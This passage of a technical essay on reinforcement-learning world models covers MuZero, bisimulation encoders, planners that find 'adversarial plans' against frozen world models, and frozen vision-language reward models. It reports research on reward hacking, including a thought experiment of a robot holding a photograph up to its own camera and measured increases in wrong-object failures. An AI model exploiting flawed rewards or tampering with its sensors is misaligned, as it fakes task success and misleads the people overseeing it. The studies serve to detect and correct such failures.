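holding up the photograph: 0.95 u(z) + 0.05 u(z₀)

so the robot holds up the photograph whenever u(z) is greater than u(z₀). More labels or a better classifier can't help, because the latent state has lost the fact that they would need to pick out. The sensors did receive it. During a reset, the camera shows the arm lifting a cup out of the drawer in one case and a sheet of paper coming away in the other.

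A value-equivalent model can go wrong in the same way even if it has separate states for the drawer and the photograph. Suppose it predicts that holding up the photograph puts the cup in the drawer. The model still assigns the correct value to every policy that acts the same way in both situations. But a utility defined on the model's "cup in the drawer" state would reward holding up the photograph.

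### What MuZero's learned model contains

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predictions with the real outcomes in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The predicted values were nearly exact over short horizons, but the errors grew with each further step, even for the policy that collected the training data. Errors were also larger for action sequences that were less likely under that policy.

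They then let MuZero's search ignore the learned policy's suggestions and try all actions evenly. With the learned model, this failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The learned policy normally keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly helps MuZero represent values and policies, and adds little as a simulator. So the latent state may not even predict reward correctly for an unfamiliar action such as covering a lens.

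In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained a decoder to turn MuZero's latent states back into images. In Go and Gomoku it recovered the stones accurately in familiar positions. In Breakout the ball was missing, and in Ms. Pacman the ghosts were blurry. The images got worse as the model predicted further ahead, and in the Atari games they degraded badly beyond the five steps used in training.

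The latent state may have encoded the ball even though it is missing from the decoded images. This agent averaged about 359 points in Breakout, which would be hard without tracking the ball, and the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely raises the reconstruction loss. However, Guei and colleagues added that loss to MuZero's training, so the latent states of an ordinary MuZero may contain less than these images suggest.

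Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that when the model is stochastic, losses like MuZero's can favor a model with less variation than the real environment. Suppose moving the cup leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 otherwise. The variance of the outcome is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9. The loss is the squared difference between a value sampled from the model and one sampled from the environment. It averages 18 for the correct model, because both samples vary, but only 9 for a model that always predicts a state worth 9.

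That state has the right average value, but the cup in it is neither in the drawer nor on the counter. The paper shows that a correction using several samples from the model fixes the problem for model learning. It also proves that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead, even in a random environment. This supports the usual practice in MuZero-style agents, but a predicted latent state can still give correct values without representing a possible location of the cup.

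### What bisimulation encoders merge in practice

Bisimulation encoders don't reliably merge exactly the states that the theory says they should, and they can merge too many. If a robot has never succeeded, all its rewards are 0, and a distance of 0 between every pair of states satisfies the equation. The cup on the counter and the cup on the floor get the same vector. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the observed rewards in the equation with predicted ones to prevent this collapse. Its proof relies on the predictions containing random error, so a distance above 0 need not reflect a real difference between two states. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DBC's latent vectors can also grow without limit, and that later work constrains their size.

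Encoders can also merge too few situations. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) proves that the full metric ignores irrelevant noise but that the version based on the current policy, which DBC uses, may not ignore it, even when that policy is optimal. The policy-based version also treats two situations as identical if their rewards differ only after an action that the policy never takes. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes another failure, an inability to represent certain distinct situations, to an imprecise definition of the reward difference, and proposes a revised metric.

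### Reconstruction, feature prediction and reward

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* arranges training methods on a spectrum from those that keep most of the observation to those that keep only what matters for the task. It also restates the standard result that, if the transition, observation and reward models are known, an exact belief state is enough to compute optimal values for *any* reward defined on the hidden state. With such a state, designers could add a utility for the cup after training. A value-equivalent latent state supports the reward it was trained on but is not guaranteed to support others.

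| Training signal | Examples | What the training penalizes | Can it merge the drawer and the photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The Dreamer 4 tokenizer; DreamerV3, which also predicts rewards | Wrong pixels | Yes, if the images are nearly identical and the latent state has no memory |
| Feature prediction | V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel | Wrong encodings of hidden patches or later frames | Yes, and it can also drop details such as glare on the paper |
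| Reward and next latent state | DeepMDP; TD-MPC2, which also predicts values | Wrong rewards and wrong latent predictions | Yes, even if the images differ clearly |
| Reward, value and moves | MuZero | Wrong rewards, values and moves | Yes, even if the images differ clearly |
| Bisimulation distance | DBC | Distances that don't match differences in reward | Yes, and exact training requires it |

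Reconstruction most strongly encourages the latent state to record the paper's edge or the glare, but it doesn't guarantee that the latent state represents the scene accurately. Hansen and Wang describe a frozen tokenizer that, given a maze layout it had never seen, could reproduce the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze from its training data. Similarly, if the training images didn't include a photograph on a lens, a tokenizer could reconstruct it as the nearest familiar scene, a real drawer.

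*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* emphasizes that a state can retain enough information to predict observations well and still lack a distinction that affects reward.

### Whether many goals force a fuller model

All these examples use a single reward, and an agent with many goals must distinguish more situations. Suppose the robot must sometimes hand the cup to a person, who confirms receiving it. Reaching toward the counter now succeeds in the photograph situation and fails in the drawer situation. An encoder that merges the two situations can no longer predict the rewards.

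Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then take that action there", with up to n steps in sequence or several such sequences as alternatives. For every goal, it must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

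√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Under one, an action must produce a certain outcome at most k times in a series of attempts, and under the other, more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. As k rises, the agent switches from one goal to the other, and the probability of the outcome can be estimated from the value of k at which it switches. For an action that succeeds with P = 0.9, testing an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 gives an estimate of P to within about 0.045.

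For rare events the bound is much weaker. If P = 0.001, the same agent's error can be 0.005, several times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. In their experiments, agents in a random environment with 20 states failed completely at some goals, but the extracted model's average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

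The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed dynamics, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent observes the state fully. The last assumption removes the photograph problem, because a robot that sees the true state already knows where the cup is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with partial observations and random policies, provided δ is below 1/2. But the goals still refer to real states, so the agent may achieve a goal without realizing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

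That exception covers agents whose goals are images. A robot with a stack of photographs could satisfy a thousand goal images by holding the right photograph up to its camera each time, without having to learn where the cup is. More goals help only if the robot can't fake success at them in the same way. Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem shows that the policy contains a model, but not how the agent uses it. Designers who want to define a utility over the latent state would still have to find which part of that state represents the cup.

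### Is it accurate to say that the latent state refers only to reward?

Value-equivalent training requires only that the latent state predict reward and the values and actions that follow from it. The latent state contains more than that, because predicting rewards over many steps requires tracking much of what causes them. In Go, this includes the positions of the stones. Most current agents, including DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, also train their latent states on other signals.

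The phrase also hides the question of where the reward comes from. Suppose a person opens the drawer and gives a reward of 1 only if the cup is inside. Waiting is then worth 10 in the drawer situation and 0 in the photograph situation. For policies whose values change smoothly across the latent space, Gelada and colleagues bound the difference in value between two merged states. If the latent transitions are exact, the bound is

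2 × (largest reward error) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, if two situations differ by 10 in discounted return, a model that represents them identically must have a reward error of at least 0.5 somewhere. Predicting a reward of 0.5 for both gives exactly that error. A model with a smaller worst-case error must represent them differently.

Actual training minimizes the average error instead. If the photograph appears in one training step out of 1,000, a model that merges the situations and always predicts 1 has an average error of only 0.001. So even with an accurate reward, the latent state will reliably represent the cup's location only if the training data contain enough cases in which the image doesn't match where the cup is.

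## What happens when a planner searches against a frozen world model

Latent planners such as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel choose by evaluation and keep their reward function fixed, so they meet two of the six conditions by design. Correct reading is harder to guarantee because the planner scores future states that the world model predicts. If a prediction is wrong, a plan that leaves the cup on the counter can have a predicted distance to the goal near zero, even though every sensor works and nothing in the agent has changed.

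### Why search finds the model's mistakes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, split the predicted cost of a plan a into two parts,

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a),

where c_real is the cost computed from the image the agent really ends up with, and ε is the prediction error. A plan can have a low predicted cost because it works or because ε is strongly negative. The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is that a large negative error decides the choice.

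Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cup robot has one good plan with a real cost of 1 and many bad plans with a real cost of 4. The model's errors in predicting cost are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Among 300 bad plans, the lowest predicted cost is about 1.1 on average, almost level with the good plan. Among 9,000 bad plans, it is about 0.2, so the planner will usually choose a bad plan, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

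The cross-entropy method can make the problem worse because it samples each round of plans near the best-scoring plans from the last round. If the model's errors made those plans score too well, the search moves toward the region where the model is wrong. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same risk and concludes that a low predicted distance to the goal is not enough evidence that a plan reaches it.

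You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a bound on the damage. Let D(u) be the true final distance of plan u and D̂(u) the predicted one. Let û be the plan the planner picks and u* the best plan. Since û has the lowest predicted distance,

D(û) − D(u*) ≤ [D̂(u*) − D(u*)] + max over u of [D(u) − D̂(u)].

The maximum is the largest underestimate of the distance to the goal among the candidate plans, which You et al. call the depth of a hole. If the model is 0.2 too pessimistic about the best plan and 3 too optimistic about another, the chosen plan can end up to 3.2 further from the goal than the best one. Overestimating the distance for a bad plan does no harm, because the planner would not have picked that plan anyway. You et al. conclude that only underestimates matter, but their formula also includes an overestimate for the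 best plan, which can make the planner pass over it.

Training doesn't limit how deep a hole can be, because the training loss is averaged over recorded data and a hole can lie at actions the data don't contain. In experiments by You and colleagues, success differed by 14 points between training runs and had almost no correlation with one-step validation error.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

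Benchmarks usually report only whether an episode succeeds, not what happens during the search. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) took released checkpoints of three latent world models, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM, and executed the planner's current plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state. They compared the predicted cost with the same cost computed from the frame the simulator reached. They call a plan *adversarial* when it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails in the simulator. The term comes from image classifiers, where a program can adjust a mosaic of colored blocks until the classifier wrongly labels it a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

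In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in the other room. DINO-WM's success rate on 148 problems rose to 0.56 after 11 planning iterations, then fell to 0.39 after the standard 30 and to 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost rose after iteration 11. LeWorldModel's success rate fell less, from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on the cube-moving task and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

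Of the problems a planner solves at some iteration, the *adversarial rate* is the share that its final plan fails. On Wall it was 52%. The failing final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one on every problem where Tian and colleagues could compare them (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), so random variation alone doesn't explain the failures. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the adversarial rate was between 14% and 68%. In the other six it was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero, so a long search against a frozen model can also be safe.

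Limiting every action to the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range. On Cube, the model mispredicts sequences of actions even when each action is within that range.

The model's own predictions don't show which plans will fail. As a detector of failing plans, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. This is expected because the planner selects plans whose predicted final states look like the goal.

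### Mislabelled positions and the round-trip check

On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. In the recorded frames the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates with a normal validation loss, and it predicts half the true change in position for a given action. To move the agent 10 units, the planner therefore chooses 10 units of action, which move it 20. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate to 5% and raised success from 0.39 to 0.82. The same fine-tuning on the original labels gave a success rate of only 0.42 on a sample of 50 problems, so the improvement came from correcting the labels. The Cube results show that adversarial plans can also occur where nobody has found such an error.

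Their repair, the *round-trip check*, doesn't need corrected data. These models predict one state for every block of five actions. A small network g, trained on real consecutive frames, looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The check then compares this estimate with the sum in the plan:

r(a) = (1/H) Σ over t of ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

c̃(a) = ĉ(a) + λ r(a),  with λ = β σ(ĉ) / σ(r)

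Here H is the number of blocks, s(aₜ) is the sum of the actions in block t, and ĉ is the ordinary predicted cost. The σ terms are standard deviations over the candidates in the current iteration, and they keep the penalty in proportion to the costs as the costs shrink. The designers choose β on separate problems.

The check uses the sum of the actions because two states don't determine the individual actions. The action blocks (2, −1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) both sum to 3 and can end in the same place. On TwoRoom, a network given only the two states explained 96% of the variation in the sum and none of the variation in single actions.

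The planner switches to the genuine plan when

λ [r(adversarial) − r(genuine)] > ĉ(genuine) − ĉ(adversarial).

Suppose the adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a mismatch of 25, while the genuine plan has 0.6 and 1. With the mismatch weighted by λ = 0.02, the total costs are 0.70 and 0.62, so the planner chooses the genuine plan. The check only has to rank candidates for one problem correctly, which is easier than deciding whether any single plan is adversarial.

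| Adversarial rate | Task | World model | Planner | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 52% | Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 47% | Reacher | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 32% | Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 17% | Cube | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16% | Cube | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 |
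| 14% | Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 8% | PushT | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 6% | PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0% | PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0% | PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 |

CEM is the cross-entropy method. MPPI is a related planner that averages all the candidate plans, giving more weight to those that score better. MPPI's adversarial rates are for this average plan, while its success rates are for a sampled plan, as in its released version.

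The check adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. It helps most where the adversarial rate is high, and it can hurt where the planner was already sound, as with JEPA-WM on PushT. It helps little on Reacher, where the actions are joint torques whose effects don't simply add together. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. This suggests that a long enough search starts to exploit the check as well, although success on Cube did not fall.

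### Failures of search and failures of scoring

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. To distinguish this from a scoring error, Jia and colleagues use the planner's own model to compute the cost of a plan known to work. If that plan has a lower cost than every plan the planner tried, the search was at fault. Otherwise, the scoring was at fault.

On PushT, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the scoring was at fault in all 67 of DINO-WM's failures. In one of them, the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The goal distance on Metaworld separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when computed from real outcomes, but only 0.54 when computed from predictions. With four times as many candidates in the search, DINO-WM solved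 43 of 112 tasks, down from 45. JEPA-WM solved 34, up from 27, but that gain could be chance.

In their results on Wall, the search was at fault in 19 of 25 failures. This can be true alongside the seemingly contradictory results of Tian and colleagues, because a model can rank a known solution above an adversarial plan and still rank that adversarial plan above a rougher one that would have worked. The test also doesn't check whether an earlier iteration had already solved the problem.

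The kind of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues kept the PushT task and the planner the same but stored the weights of DINO-WM's predictor with fewer bits. Scoring caused 22% of the failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits, and 91% at 4 bits.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, compared two sets of 30 plans from LeWorldModel's final 300 candidates: those with the lowest predicted cost and those whose real outcomes had the lowest cost. The two sets shared about 3 or 4 plans, and chance would give 3. Computing the cost from real outcomes instead of predicted ones raised its correlation with physical error from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT and from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with real outcomes for all five model families they tested, so the goal distance used as the cost is a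 poor guide there to the cube's position among the final candidates.

The planner can therefore score a plan wrongly because the predictor supplies a wrong state or because the distance misjudges a correct one. The goal vector is also a weak point. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Spoofing the Latent State* that barely visible changes to a goal image can misdirect LeWorldModel's planner.

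### Hallucination and gaps in the data

Researchers call it hallucination when a world model predicts a plausible future that differs from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds. In perceptual hallucination, the encoder misrepresents the current scene, as with the maze drawn with the wrong walls. In action-marginalized hallucination, the model predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. In scene-diverging hallucination, a long prediction drifts into impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

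They attribute all three mainly to situations that are rare in the training data, and they measure the risk in three ways. The first is to decode a predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again and measure how far the result is from the original state. The other two measure how unstable a prediction is while the model generates it and how much it varies between random seeds. When corrected for how much the scene moves, each measure had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with the actual prediction error on 9,000 held-out sequences.

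This seems more hopeful than the near-chance detection scores of Tian and colleagues, but Hansen and Wang used recorded sequences that no planner had optimized, whereas adversarial plans are selected by a search for good-looking predictions. Tian and colleagues did not test these measures on adversarial plans, so the measures may still do better than the scores that failed.

Collecting more data helps. Hansen and Wang let a planner seek out situations where their first measure was high, and trained the model further on 50 such episodes for each of ten new tasks. The model's average planning score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random actions score 0.12. With recordings of experts or human players, the score was 0.36.

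### What generalization theory guarantees

Cui and colleagues connect training error to the *regret* of a latent planner, meaning how much less likely its plan is to reach the goal image than the best plan. For a plan of T steps, they prove

regret ≤ 2 T c₃ √(max over actions a of R(a)),

where R(a) is the model's training risk for action a. The constant c₃ is the largest value of √(w(x_g | a) / w(x₀)), which compares how often a goal image follows an action with how often the starting image occurs. The bound grows with the length of the plan and depends on the action that the model predicts worst.

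The regret bound is weak for unusual starting points. Suppose the starting image is 100 times rarer than the goal image, so that c₃ is 10, and the plan has five steps. The bound is then 100√R. Since regret can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if R is below 0.0001. The proof also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that, averaged over goals, every action leads to a goal image equally often.

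In Cui and colleagues' tests with DINO-WM on PushT, success fell from 64% to 25% and then 7% as the horizon grew from 25 to 50 and then 75. Fresh observations can limit this build-up of errors. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner with a 30-step lookahead succeeded in 36% of episodes when it used only its own predictions, and in 52% when it observed the real outcome and replanned after each control step.

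### Is an adversarial plan a form of wireheading?

The case for calling this wireheading is that the planner was built to minimize a number and has found actions that minimize it without completing the task. Ring and Orseau's agent does the same with a delusion box. On Wall, the planner even abandons a working plan for one that only scores better, much as a policy trained on a learned reward model can learn to exploit that model's errors. An adversarial plan could also count as one of Demski's "generalized delusion boxes".

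An adversarial plan does not interfere with the camera, the encoder or the distance function. After the plan fails, the next image shows the agent on the wrong side of the wall, and the distance function rates that state as far from the goal. The agent's success was only predicted, and it ends with the next observation, whereas an agent in a delusion box keeps receiving its maximum reward. Replanning therefore helps against adversarial plans, but it would not help against a photograph that stays in front of the lens.

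Adversarial plans and the photograph also respond differently to a better model. Correcting the position labels removed most of the adversarial plans on Wall, whereas better predictions make a single-frame planner more likely to use the photograph. An adversarial plan is a mistake by the agent's own standard, which the photograph satisfies. The stronger case is therefore for calling an adversarial plan a misreading rather than wireheading.

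The line between reward hacking and tampering is less clear for an agent such as Dreamer 4, which improves its policy entirely on imagined futures, because no new observations correct the predicted reward. Even so, the policy would be exploiting a faulty measurement, which is closer to reward hacking.

### What Hibbard assumed about the model

Hibbard's proof assumes a correct model and defines utility on the model's copy of the hidden variable, not on the variable itself. If the copy were wrong, the proof would not apply to the real variable. Adversarial plans also can't arise in his example. The agent has only 16 possible actions, and none of them affects the three hidden variables, so it can't be wrong about what its actions do to the world beyond its sensors. A latent planner has to predict those effects for thousands of candidate plans per decision.

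Hibbard suggested that an agent could decide when its model was good enough to end training by checking how accurate its predictions were. That check isn't sufficient. The Wall model that Tian and colleagues tested had a normal validation loss, and its errors became serious only when a planner searched for actions that exploited them. The check would also have to cover the plans that the agent's own search selects.

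Hibbard also recommended that agents in the real world keep learning after the training phase, alternating between learning and acting depending on how accurate their predictions are. Freezing the world model removes this chance to correct its errors.

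## Frozen vision-language models as reward functions

Adversarial plans arise because a world model mispredicts what will happen. Many robot-learning systems avoid this error by scoring only what has already happened. A camera records the robot's actions, and a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) scores how well the video fits an instruction such as "put the cup in the drawer". The robot's policy learns from that score. Engineers train the vision-language model beforehand on other data and freeze it, so these systems are a fairly direct test of correct reading, the condition that the reward function can tell whether the task is done.

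### Similarity scores and success scores

Some of these rewards measure similarity between embeddings. CLIP, a widely used model, has an image encoder and a text encoder that learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. According to Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, systems such as RoboCLIP compare the embedding of what the robot sees with the embedding of the task description. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

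r = (z · z_ℓ) / (‖z‖ ‖z_ℓ‖),

where z encodes the image and z_ℓ encodes the instruction. If the cup robot's image has the vector (3, 4) and the instruction has (4, 3), the reward is 24 / 25 = 0.96. This is a latent-goal reward with a sentence in place of the goal picture.

VIP and LIV, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, use encoders trained specifically for robot rewards. VIP trains on videos so that the distance between the embeddings of the current image and a goal image measures how much of the task remains. LIV also handles language, so its reward can be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the last camera image and the instruction.

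Other models output a score directly. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes vision-language models to grade a whole video from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion). *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, the model estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete.

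Vision-language reward models need examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues made failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting it off early. When they trained their smaller model without these examples, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale. Liang and colleagues also played parts of videos backwards to show progress being undone, and trained Robometer to pick the better of two attempts.

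### What freezing secures

The reward-head robot switched to tapping on the counter because training updated its reward head on a corrupted reward. A frozen model isn't updated during training, so the robot can't change its weights without breaking into the computer that stores them. It also gives the same video and instruction the same score throughout training, unlike an evaluator that engineers keep updating.

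Freezing the model also preserves its mistakes. It doesn't make the robot choose actions by evaluation, because the policy still learns from the score, as in Metoyer's experiments. The models described here receive images and an instruction but no record of the robot's actions. Eight frames might show a sheet of paper moving in front of the lens, but a reward model can use this only if it learned in training what that means.

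### How well the rewards work

Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result. The policy's success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50% with RoboReward's scores and to 75% with a person's scores. Its success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward's scores and to 90% with a person's. In simulation, reward models with lower error on held-out videos produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues concluded that accuracy on such videos is a good guide to how useful a reward model will be.

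Liang and colleagues found errors that explain part of the gap to human rewards. RoboReward frequently gave top scores to robots doing an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the wrong behavior. In another video, a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder, and RoboReward's progress score stayed high while Robometer's fell sharply. When the same robot policy was trained with each model on a one-stage task, Robometer raised its success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward's reached 55%.

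A reward model's accuracy on held-out data is a limited guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model reaches that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. This happens because optimization changes which situations occur. If one in 10,000 test videos shows the wrong drawer opening, a reward model that gives that video a perfect score loses almost no accuracy, but a policy trained on that model may open the wrong drawer every time.

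### More successes and more wrong drawers

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, measured this effect with Robometer. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. A failed attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimeters further.

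The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Luo and colleagues first trained it on demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with PPO, using Robometer's success probability at the last of eight frames as the reward. Each run used 5,040 attempts. They judged the outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never received. As a control, they trained the same starting policy with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

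The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

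All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes. Robometer's method combines progress estimates with a rule that ends an episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, that rule would have ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

Someone who watched only the success rate would conclude that training had worked. A standard accuracy check would have been reassuring too. On the starting policy's attempts, a random success scored higher than a random failure with probability 0.850 (a measure called AUROC). Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 0.539. The overall figure hides this because most failures were of other kinds, such as barely moving a drawer, and Robometer recognized those easily. With 72 wrong-object failures among 424,

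0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914.

Luo and colleagues then rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "Pick up the cup", all of Robometer's average scores fell below 0.02, so the kind of task affects its score. But with the instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.602. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher.

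### The rule for which outcomes grow

A wrong-object failure doesn't have to score higher than a success for training to make it more common. Luo and colleagues show this with a standard model of fine-tuning, in which the policy π seeks a high score r but pays a price β for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

maximize E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL measures how much the two policies differ in the attempts they produce. The best policy reweights each possible attempt τ by an exponential of its score,

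π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β).

Let t = 1/β be the strength of the optimization, and let p₀(c) be the starting share of an outcome c. After optimization its share is

p_t(c) = p₀(c) · E[e^(tr) | c] / E[e^(tr)],

where the averages run over the starting policy's attempts. Taking the logarithm and differentiating at t = 0 gives

d log p_t(c) / dt = E[r | c] − E[r].

Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average over all attempts.

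In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. To simplify, suppose every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, and let t = 2.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Weight e^(2r) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% |
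| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.4% |

Both high-scoring outcomes become more common as the other failures become less common. The measured shares after training were about 27% and 25%, so even this crude version comes close to them.

The result of strong optimization depends on which attempts score highest. Luo and colleagues' second starting policy had already been trained in part on learned rewards, and Robometer scored its wrong-object failures above its successes. Wrong-object failures made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts by this policy and the policies trained from it. In a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy, two runs concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell to 4 in both.

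### Predicting the effect before training

Luo and colleagues then tested the rule by predicting the result of a second task in advance. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it failed to stack the target, it had usually stacked the decoy instead. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes, not between the score for a success and the average over all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, so the researchers predicted trouble only if the decoy was there.

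| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy in second | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy in first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, training with both near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

The first row is evidence against Robometer, but task success rose to 88% and 84% in the other two arrangements, which shows that a flawed reward can produce a good policy. The outcome depended on the cubes' positions, which have nothing to do with whether the robot followed the instruction.

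The rule held in all nine studies with full fine-tuning, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. The check needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, scored by the reward model and labeled by outcome. But designers have to think of the wrong outcome first, because the check compares only the outcomes they have labeled.

LIV gave a similar result for embedding rewards. In four stacking runs with the simpler set-up, LIV's average cosine rose from about −0.170 to −0.163 in tests with a blue decoy, while successes fell from 81 to 16 of 256 attempts and wrong-object stacks rose from 72 to 177. Selectors trained on true success reached 226 successes but had a lower LIV cosine than the starting policy. LIV did not increase wrong-object failures in the drawer task or in stacking with the near-red decoy.

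### Scoring a redrawn scene

The explanation also suggests fixing the reward by removing the credit a robot gets for moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state, put those objects back where they had started, rendered the eight frames again and rescored them with the same frozen Robometer. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked as if nothing had happened. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

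Training on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, close to the result of training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-object stacks remained. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help. Withholding reward whenever another object moved did not help either, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer.

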